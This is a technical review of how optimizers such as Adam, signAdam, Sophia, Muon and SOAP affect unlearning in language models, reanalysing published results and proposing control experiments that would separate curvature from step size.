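SignAdam discards the size of every gradient, along with any information about curvature that the size might carry, yet it removed verbatim recall as well as Adam did. On the news task, it also left slightly less factual knowledge of the forget set than Adam (45.6 against 48.2) and retained almost as much other knowledge. These results, and the finding that Sophia forgot no more than the simpler methods, are evidence against curvature as the source of gains under NPO. The optimizers also tied in SOUL's NPO runs on TOFU.

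The results on the books task are weaker evidence. Recall was zero with Adam, signAdam and signSGD, so it can't show any differences in forgetting between them. Even a model that had never read Harry Potter would score above zero, because its continuation of a passage would share a few words with the book. SignAdam also lost far more retained knowledge than Adam did (31 points against 13), so the two weren't equally good at unlearning.

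Lang and colleagues also tested Sophia with only one forgetting loss, and not with GradDiff, which SOUL used for the result that most needs explaining. They ran GradDiff only with Adam and the sign-based methods. On the books task, recall was again zero with all three optimizers, but retained knowledge was 46.0 with Adam and 25.3 with signAdam.

### Longer steps may explain the differences in robustness

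Lang and colleagues think compressed steps make a model more tolerant of small changes to its weights. They compare the compression to a denoiser that maps slightly different weights onto the same values. But signAdam rounds only the steps, and the weights can still take any value, so it isn't clear why this would protect them from much coarser rounding later.

A simpler explanation is how far the weights moved. If the 4-bit values are 0.008 apart, a weight that has moved by 0.001 has about a one in eight chance of rounding to a different value, while one that has moved by 0.004 has an even chance. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more robust to quantization.

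They searched the same range of learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, for Adam and its compressed versions. When gradients are mostly noise, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate, while signAdam moves it by the full learning rate. In that case, signAdam's steps would be about twice as long as Adam's even with signAdam at the lowest rate in the range and Adam at the highest. Longer steps would also explain why signAdam lost so much retained knowledge on the books task.

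This account explains Sophia less well. If Sophia mostly takes sign steps, it should be about as robust as signAdam, but it was less robust than Adam. One possible reason is that NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets. Under SOUL's published version of Sophia, a typical weight's steps would shrink with the gradient, from η to about 0.04η in the earlier example. Adam would partly cancel the shrinkage, and signAdam's step size would be unaffected by it. Sophia would then move the weights least and signAdam most, which matches the order of robustness.

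This depends on details that Lang and colleagues do not report. Their appendix gives no learning rate or other settings for Sophia, and they do not measure how far any optimizer moved the weights. With the official Sophia code, steps tend to grow as gradients shrink, which would favor the opposite order. Sophia could have done worst because of its curvature estimate, its step length or poor tuning.

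### Relearning, interpolation and a hybrid

They also tested whether 100 steps of fine-tuning on forget-set examples would restore the lost knowledge, but they report no results for Sophia in this test. On the books task with NPO, the knowledge score rose from 0 to 34.8 with Adam, 25.8 with signAdam and 20.6 with signSGD. With the zeroth-order method, it fell from 23.9 to 16.4. On the news task, signAdam ended at 35.3 and Adam at 50.0.

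An interpolation test checks whether two optimizers have found similar solutions. It mixes their final weights,

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂,

and evaluates the model as α goes from 0 to 1. If the scores stay level all the way, the two solutions probably lie in the same basin, a connected region where the model behaves similarly. Lang and colleagues found this for signSGD and signAdam when they mixed each with Adam, but not for the zeroth-order method. They did not include Sophia.

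The result supports the view that sign steps and Adam's steps lead to similar kinds of solution. However, short fine-tuning runs from the same starting weights are likely to end close together whatever the optimizer. The zeroth-order result is also partly guaranteed by the endpoints. On the books task, the zeroth-order model had a verbatim recall of 20.7 and Adam's had 0, so the score had to change somewhere along the line between them.

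Finally, Lang and colleagues alternated blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps. On the books task with NPO, this hybrid kept recall at zero after quantization and knowledge at zero after relearning, and it scored slightly higher than Adam on retained knowledge (54.8 against 53.7). On the news task, it limited recall after quantization to 8.4 but lost more retained knowledge. The hybrid runs lasted up to 1,000 steps and used learning rates up to five times the highest rate for Adam, so the distance the weights moved could account for some of this robustness too.

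### Separate averages for forgetting and retaining

With GradDiff, forget and retain gradients can cancel in Adam's averages, as they can in SOUL's curvature estimate. *DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025) combines adaptive learning rates with separate momentum for the two losses. The method is meant to make unlearning less sensitive to its settings, and the paper reports better results on image classifiers, image generators and language models.

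*DualOptim+* (2026) combines shared and separate averages. In one group of its language-model runs, the overall score for forgetting and utility was 55.7 when the optimizer trained on both losses jointly and 74.1 when it alternated between them. Fully separate averages raised the score to 74.3, and the combination raised it to 75.0. Alternation also gave most of the improvement with two other forget sets. Storing the averages in 8 bits changed the overall score by less than half a point in these runs, so a precise squared-gradient average doesn't seem to matter much.

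### A tuned comparison with Muon and Shampoo

*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared Sophia and AdamW with three optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole. Such optimizers had been the fastest in Wen and colleagues' pretraining study.

Any gradient matrix G can be written as

G = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V contain perpendicular output and input directions, and Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each pair, called its singular values. The ideal update in *Spectral Unlearning* is

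W ← W − ηUVᵀ,

which sets all the strengths to 1. If G has singular values of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves a hundred times further along the first pair of directions, while this update moves equally far along both. It is the matrix counterpart of a sign step.

Muon approximates this update from the momentum alone and stores no curvature estimate. KL-Shampoo and SOAP also keep running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how gradients for different weights vary together. SOAP uses these averages to find a better set of directions, then runs an Adam-like update along those directions. The averages resemble K-FAC's two factors, but they come from the combined unlearning loss, whereas K-FADE measures curvature only on retained data.

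Choi and colleagues used TOFU with two Llama-3.2 models of one and three billion parameters, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They fixed the retain weight at 1 for every optimizer when using GradDiff and NPO, which removes the mismatch in λ that complicates SOUL. They searched nine learning rates separately for each optimizer and task. The table shows their aggregate score, the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. Retrained models scored between 0.72 and 0.74.

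| Loss, model and forget set | AdamW | Sophia | Muon | SOAP | Learning rate, AdamW | Learning rate, Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 1B, 5% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| GradDiff, 1B, 10% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| GradDiff, 3B, 5% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| GradDiff, 3B, 10% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
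| NPO, 1B, 5% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NPO, 1B, 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NPO, 3B, 5% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NPO, 3B, 10% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Sophia was within 0.03 of AdamW in five of the eight rows and clearly better in three. The biggest gap, with GradDiff on the larger model and forget set, looks much like SOUL's main result. Both optimizers used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and AdamW produced little forgetting. Its forgetting score was 0.25, compared with 0.57 for Sophia, but its utility was higher (0.63 against 0.47).

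That gap may come from the spacing of the learning rates in the search. The next rate on the grid was 10⁻⁵, twice as high, and the AdamW model must have scored even worse there. For the 5% forget set, Choi and colleagues added an intermediate rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶, which was the best for Sophia. They do not mention trying it on the 10% set, where it might have suited AdamW.

The two large NPO gaps are harder to explain. Choi and colleagues attribute them to AdamW converging too slowly to finish in ten epochs on the smaller forget set. If so, a higher learning rate should have helped, but their search chose a lower rate for AdamW than it did on the 10% set, where AdamW had twice as many steps. Sophia also had higher utility than AdamW in both cases, so its advantage was not only that it forgot more.

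With a third loss, RMU, Sophia scored well below AdamW on the smaller model with the 10% forget set (0.56 against 0.69) and within 0.03 of it in the other three tests.

Sophia's best learning rate was lower than AdamW's in some tests and higher in others, which doesn't support a large, constant difference in step length. If Sophia moved the weights three to five times as far as AdamW at the same rate, as estimated earlier for SOUL, its best rate should usually have been several times lower. Choi and colleagues averaged gradients over 16 or 32 examples per update, whereas SOUL used one, so their gradients were less noisy and sign steps had less of an advantage.

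Their Sophia runs probably made little use of curvature. The main text describes Hutchinson's estimator, but the appendix lists Sophia-G with SOUL's settings, including the minimum denominator of 10⁻⁵ that overrides the squared gradient for nearly every weight. In pretraining, Sophia's curvature estimate seemed to help by making longer steps safe. There is no sign of that here, since Sophia with GradDiff became unstable above a narrow range of learning rates, much like AdamW.

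SOAP had the best or joint best score in every row and stayed close to its peak over a wider range of learning rates. Its lead over Sophia was 0.03 to 0.08 with GradDiff but only 0.01 with NPO. Choi and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimizer, so a poorly chosen learning rate is less likely to explain the GradDiff results than it was in SOUL. However, they did not compare the optimizers at equal distances from the original weights.

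Muon scored nearly as well as SOAP on the smaller model, but with GradDiff on the larger one it fell 0.09 and 0.11 behind. SOAP's averages of how gradients vary together, which Muon doesn't keep, may therefore help with GradDiff. These averages describe the gradients of the unlearning loss and don't directly measure its curvature.

On WMDP, Choi and colleagues compared only AdamW and SOAP. With NPO, SOAP lowered biology accuracy to 40.9%, compared with 51.2% for AdamW, and kept MMLU accuracy slightly higher (55.8% against 54.2%). With RMU, the two optimizers were within one percentage point of each other on both measures.

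Their relearning test conflicts with the idea that simpler optimizers make forgetting last longer. SOAP uses more information than AdamW, yet after they fine-tuned the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set, forgotten answers were harder to extract from SOAP's models than from AdamW's under each of the three losses. An optimizer's grade therefore can't by itself predict how well its forgetting will last.

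## Experiments that would separate curvature from step size

None of the studies in which Sophia unlearned better than AdamW matched how far the two optimizers moved the weights. The experiments that would settle whether curvature or step size explains Sophia's advantage are inexpensive to run, and most need only a few changed lines of code.

### Four ways in which optimizers differ

Let δ_i be the change in weight i during one step. It is a product of three factors:

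δ_i = d · a_i · s_i.

Here d is the length of the whole step, a_i is weight i's share of the movement (the squared shares add up to 1), and s_i is the direction weight i moves, +1 or −1. For example, a step of (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5, shares 0.6 and 0.8, and signs +1 and −1. Optimizers can also differ in stopping time, the number of steps before the run ends.

Doubling the learning rate turns a step of (0.3, −0.4) into (0.6, −0.8), which changes only its length. With the right learning rate, AdamW can therefore match the length of a Sophia step exactly, but not how the step is divided among the parameters. Changing the learning rate can also partly imitate a different stopping time, because twice as many steps at half the rate end in roughly the same place. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), runs with larger learning rates reached the stopping point in fewer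 steps, while runs with smaller ones left more checkpoints around it to choose from.

This separation is exact only for a single step. A longer first step leads to a different point, where the gradient's components have different relative sizes and signs, so two AdamW runs that differ only in learning rate can move in different directions overall.

Total distance is also ambiguous, because it can mean the length of the path or the distance between the initial and final weights. A weight that keeps moving back and forth by η has a long path but ends near where it started, so a comparison should report both.

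Sophia and Adam both divide the momentum by positive numbers, which cannot change its sign. Given the same gradients and momentum constant, they therefore move each weight in the same direction, apart from weight decay. Sophia's curvature estimate can affect only the length of a step and how it is divided among the weights. Newton and K-FAC steps can change the signs too. An exact Newton step also fixes the length, which *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) counts as an advantage because it saves tuning. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of curvature in an experiment, because a new curvature estimate changes the signs, the length and the division among weights at once.

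### Five controls

For all of these controls, every optimizer must use the same loss, λ, starting weights and batch order. SOUL's main comparison did not meet this condition.

| Change to the second-order optimizer | Result that favours curvature | Result that favours step size |
|---|---|---|
| Scale every update to the length of AdamW's | Its advantage remains | Its advantage disappears |
| Replace all the curvature values with one constant | It does worse at equal step length | It does equally well |
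| Shuffle the curvature values among the weights | It does worse at equal step length | It does equally well |
| Use only the sign of the momentum | It does worse at equal step length | It does equally well |
| Replace squared training gradients with a Gauss-Newton estimate | It does better at equal step length | Nothing changes |

### Matching the length of every update

At each step, the program computes both optimizers' updates from the same gradient and combines the pattern of one with the length of the other:

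δ = ‖δ_Adam‖ · δ_Sophia / ‖δ_Sophia‖.

Suppose AdamW proposes the update (0.3, −0.4), and Sophia, after clipping both entries, proposes (1, −1). Their lengths are 0.5 and 1.41. Multiplying Sophia's update by 0.354 gives (0.354, −0.354), which is as long as AdamW's but moves both weights by the same amount. The reverse experiment stretches AdamW's update to Sophia's length, giving (0.85, −1.13). With the two unmodified optimizers, this makes four runs. If damage at a given level of forgetting depends on which optimizer set the update's direction, step length does not explain the difference.

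Matching step lengths could make a large difference. In the earlier example of a noisy gradient, Sophia drifted in the right direction by 0.34η per step and Adam by 0.10η, but Sophia's typical step was η long and Adam's was about 0.25η. If every weight behaves this way, matching the lengths cuts Sophia's drift to about 0.085η, slightly less than Adam's. Sophia's 3.4-fold lead in that example therefore came entirely from longer steps.

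Matching each update equalizes the path, but the two runs can still end at different distances from the original model. To equalize those distances, an experimenter can take the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u and evaluate

θ₀ + α(θ_u − θ₀),

choosing α for each optimizer so that both models lie equally far from θ₀. This needs no training, so anyone who has the finished SOUL models could do it.

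*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) mixes weights in the same way, but to equalize retention instead of distance. The paper moves each unlearned model back towards the original until its performance on other data has recovered, then measures how much of the targeted knowledge remains. In its example, gradient ascent removed more of that knowledge and NPO preserved more performance on other data, so neither was clearly better. Once retention was equal, NPO was better. The same procedure would show whether Sophia's GradDiff model still has less of the targeted knowledge left than AdamW's after both have recovered.

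### Constant and shuffled curvature

In this example, four weights each have a forget gradient of 1. On retained data, the first weight has a curvature of 10 and the others have a curvature of 1. The table shows three ways to raise the forget loss by 1. To calculate the disturbance, we multiply each weight's squared movement by its true curvature, add the results, and halve the total.

| Divide the gradient by | Step | Step length | Disturbance |
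|---|---|---|---|
| The true curvatures (10, 1, 1, 1) | (0.03, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32) | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| A constant | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Shuffled curvatures (1, 10, 1, 1) | (0.32, 0.03, 0.32, 0.32) | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Shuffling the curvatures keeps the step length and the set of shares the same. It changes only which weight gets the small share, and this nearly quadruples the damage. If the estimates were unrelated to the real curvature, shuffling them would make no difference on average.

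The constant is a useful second comparison because shuffling can itself make results worse. Here the shuffled values did worse than the constant, which carries no curvature information, so the gap between the original and shuffled versions overstates how much curvature helps.

Sophia's squared gradients are large where the momentum tends to be large. Shuffling them breaks that link, so weights with large gradients receive small denominators and hit the clipping limit. The experimenter then has to match the step length again and should report the share of clipped weights. The shuffle should stay fixed throughout the run, because a fresh one at every step would average out to something close to the constant. Shuffling within each weight matrix keeps any information about which matrices are sensitive, while shuffling across matrices removes it, so running both versions would show whether that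 coarse information is enough.

Under Jia and colleagues' published settings, both controls should barely change the results, since the minimum denominator overrides the squared gradient for nearly every weight. A large change would suggest that their code differs from their formula. Setting the curvature estimate to zero in the GradDiff run on TOFU probably takes less compute than any other informative experiment in this field.

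The constant version of CuReNU would replace the Hessian with a multiple of the identity matrix and keep the automatic damping. Any remaining advantage over gradient descent would then come from how the method chooses its step length.

### Sign steps and better estimates

Sign momentum changes every weight by the same amount. Comparing it with Sophia, with its learning rate set so that both take steps of the same length, would show whether Sophia gains anything from the weights whose updates it doesn't clip. Lang and colleagues ran sign momentum but did not match step lengths.

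If Sophia and sign momentum tie in the sign test, and both beat AdamW at equal step length, the gain comes from dividing the movement more equally among the weights, rather than from curvature or step size. That would still be a real improvement, which no AdamW learning rate could reproduce.

The last control replaces squared training gradients with squared gradients for answers sampled from the model. As the yes-or-no example showed, this would make the curvature estimate for a memorized answer much larger. Sophia would then clip fewer weights and take shorter steps, so its results could change for reasons unrelated to the estimate's accuracy. The experimenter should adjust γ to restore the original share of clipped weights, and lower the minimum denominator so that the new estimate has an effect.

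Sampled answers give the curvature of the ordinary prediction loss, so the experimenter must also choose which data to measure it on. The Gauss-Newton derivation suggests using the retain set. Changing the answers first and then the data would separate their effects.

### First-order results depend heavily on settings

These controls would matter less if AdamW gave similar results over a wide range of settings. It does not.

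The best stopping time varies between models. With AdamW at a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁵, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists the best stopping epoch for gradient ascent as 10 on Llama2-7B and 2 on Ministral-8B. For NPO without a retain loss, the best epochs were 10 and 3. Adding a retain loss brought the best epochs closer together, to 5 and 3 for gradient ascent and 6 and 7 for NPO.

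The training loss does not show when to stop. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, varied the learning rate and random seed on the 10% TOFU task and measured each model's distance from a perfect result:

100 × √(forget² + (1 − retain)²),

where both scores run from 0 to 1. The training loss moved steadily in one direction, while this distance first shrank and then grew. In their opening example, finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and a change of model or dataset required another six.

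Learning rates don't carry over well between benchmarks. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) does not reuse TOFU's learning rates directly on RWKU, a test of forgetting famous people, because earlier work had found that some methods need much smaller rates there. It also avoids choosing the rate from one-epoch trials, because they are an unreliable guide to longer runs.

In the image-and-text experiments of *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), raising the retain weight λ weakened forgetting and improved retention. At very small values of λ on the harder task, the method began to behave like gradient ascent.

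Wang and colleagues conclude that careful tuning greatly improves older methods, and that tuned variants of gradient ascent could surpass many newer methods. Tuning may help older optimizers in the same way.

### Why one result per optimizer is not enough

In SOUL's GradDiff runs on TOFU, the model trained with Sophia forgot far more than the one trained with AdamW and answered slightly fewer retained questions correctly. These two results are not enough to tell whether the optimizers share one trade-off curve between forgetting and retention, with AdamW stopping earlier along it, or have curves that are far apart.

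To draw the curves, an experimenter runs each optimizer at many learning rates, saves checkpoints along the way, and plots retention against forgetting. If Sophia's curve lies above AdamW's at every level of forgetting, a larger AdamW step is not a substitute for Sophia. If the curves coincide, Sophia's default settings only put it at a different point on the same curve. *Forget What Comes Next* extends its tuning ranges until they cover everything from a barely changed model to one that reaches the target level of forgetting, and adds extra values wherever a small change in a setting sharply changes the results.

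Adding points to the curve by mixing weights takes little compute. Yang and colleagues report that a GradDiff run on a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 10.45 minutes, while computing a single forgetting measure takes 0.05 minutes, so about 200 evaluations take as long as one more training run. They also found that the best model often lies between the finished models, so comparing only final checkpoints can underrate an optimizer that overshoots.

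That single measure is extraction strength, which depends on how much of the true answer the model must see before it completes the rest word for word. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) tested 12 measures on models that had or had not learned the forget set, and on unlearned models before and after quantization and relearning. Extraction strength was the most reliable, with an overall score of 0.85 against 0.70 for ROUGE. But it gives the same score to a sensible refusal and a row of brackets, so a comparison involving GradDiff also needs a fluency score. *OpenUnlearning* uses a classifier that detects gibberish.

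The choice of overall score can matter more than the choice of method. When Dorna and colleagues combined forgetting and utility, GradDiff ranked first of eight methods with 0.87. When they added privacy to the score, the same GradDiff model ranked last with 0.009, because it had forgotten far more than a retrained model would. SimNPO moved from sixth to first. An optimizer that applies GradDiff more aggressively could rise on one of these rankings and fall on the other, which is another reason to publish the whole curve.

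### Equal budgets and several seeds

Comparing methods by their best runs favours the method with more runs. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, tried 3 configurations of gradient ascent and 27 of NPO. NPO has more settings to vary, but the extra trials could raise its best score even if it were no better than gradient ascent. Suppose two equally good methods have scores that vary independently across configurations and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of 27 would beat the best of 3 by about 0.06, which is as large as many of the gaps between optimizers in *Spectral Unlearning*.

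Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 trials to each method, although the grid they list for GradDiff has only 20 combinations. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) is a better example for an optimizer study. It tested 100 configurations of every method, each with the same five seeds. Gradient ascent has few settings, so its 100 configurations combined ten learning rates with ten different numbers of epochs.

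Each optimizer's tuning budget should include the number of checkpoints it can choose from. On the MUSE books task, Lang and colleagues trained with first-order optimizers for one epoch, but for the hybrid they saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one with the best retention. The hybrid's small lead over Adam in retained knowledge could come from that selection.

If every optimizer uses the same seeds, they all train on the same batches in the same order, so the experimenter can compare two optimizers by subtracting their scores for each seed. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.04, three seeds give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.10 around the average difference, and five seeds give about ±0.05. Even the three seeds in *Spectral Unlearning* may therefore be too few for its smaller gaps.

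The full set of tests is practical to run. Testing AdamW, Sophia and the five controls, each with nine learning rates and five seeds, requires 315 runs for one loss and one value of λ. These would take about 55 hours for the one-billion-parameter model, at 10.45 minutes per run, and about 158 hours for LLaMA2-7B, at the 30 minutes that GradDiff took in SOUL. Sampling answers and computing two updates at every step would add somewhat to both totals.

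### Controls run so far

The table lists the main cases, with Sophia's pretraining experiments for comparison. "Partly" marks a test that resembles the control but differs in an important way. For example, Bui and colleagues compared CuReNUS with gradient descent on the same loss, but at a different step length. Choi and colleagues included Muon, the matrix counterpart of sign momentum. Xiao and colleagues replaced low-curvature directions with random ones, which serves much the same purpose as shuffling. "Sweep" means the researchers tried a range of step sizes instead of matching the size of each update. McKinney and colleagues included the identity matrix among their K-FADE variants but discussed only the other estimates.

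| Case | Constant curvature | Shuffled curvature | Sign momentum | Matched step length | Better curvature estimate | Trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia in pretraining (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| SOUL (Jia and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| CuReNU and CuReNUS (Bui and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | No | – | No |
| K-FADE (McKinney and colleagues) | Yes, but not discussed | No | No | Sweep | Yes | Yes |
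| *CurvDelta* (Xiao and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | No | Sweep | No | Partly |
| *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, at unmatched length | No | No | No |
| *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi and colleagues) | No | No | Partly | Sweep | No | Partly |
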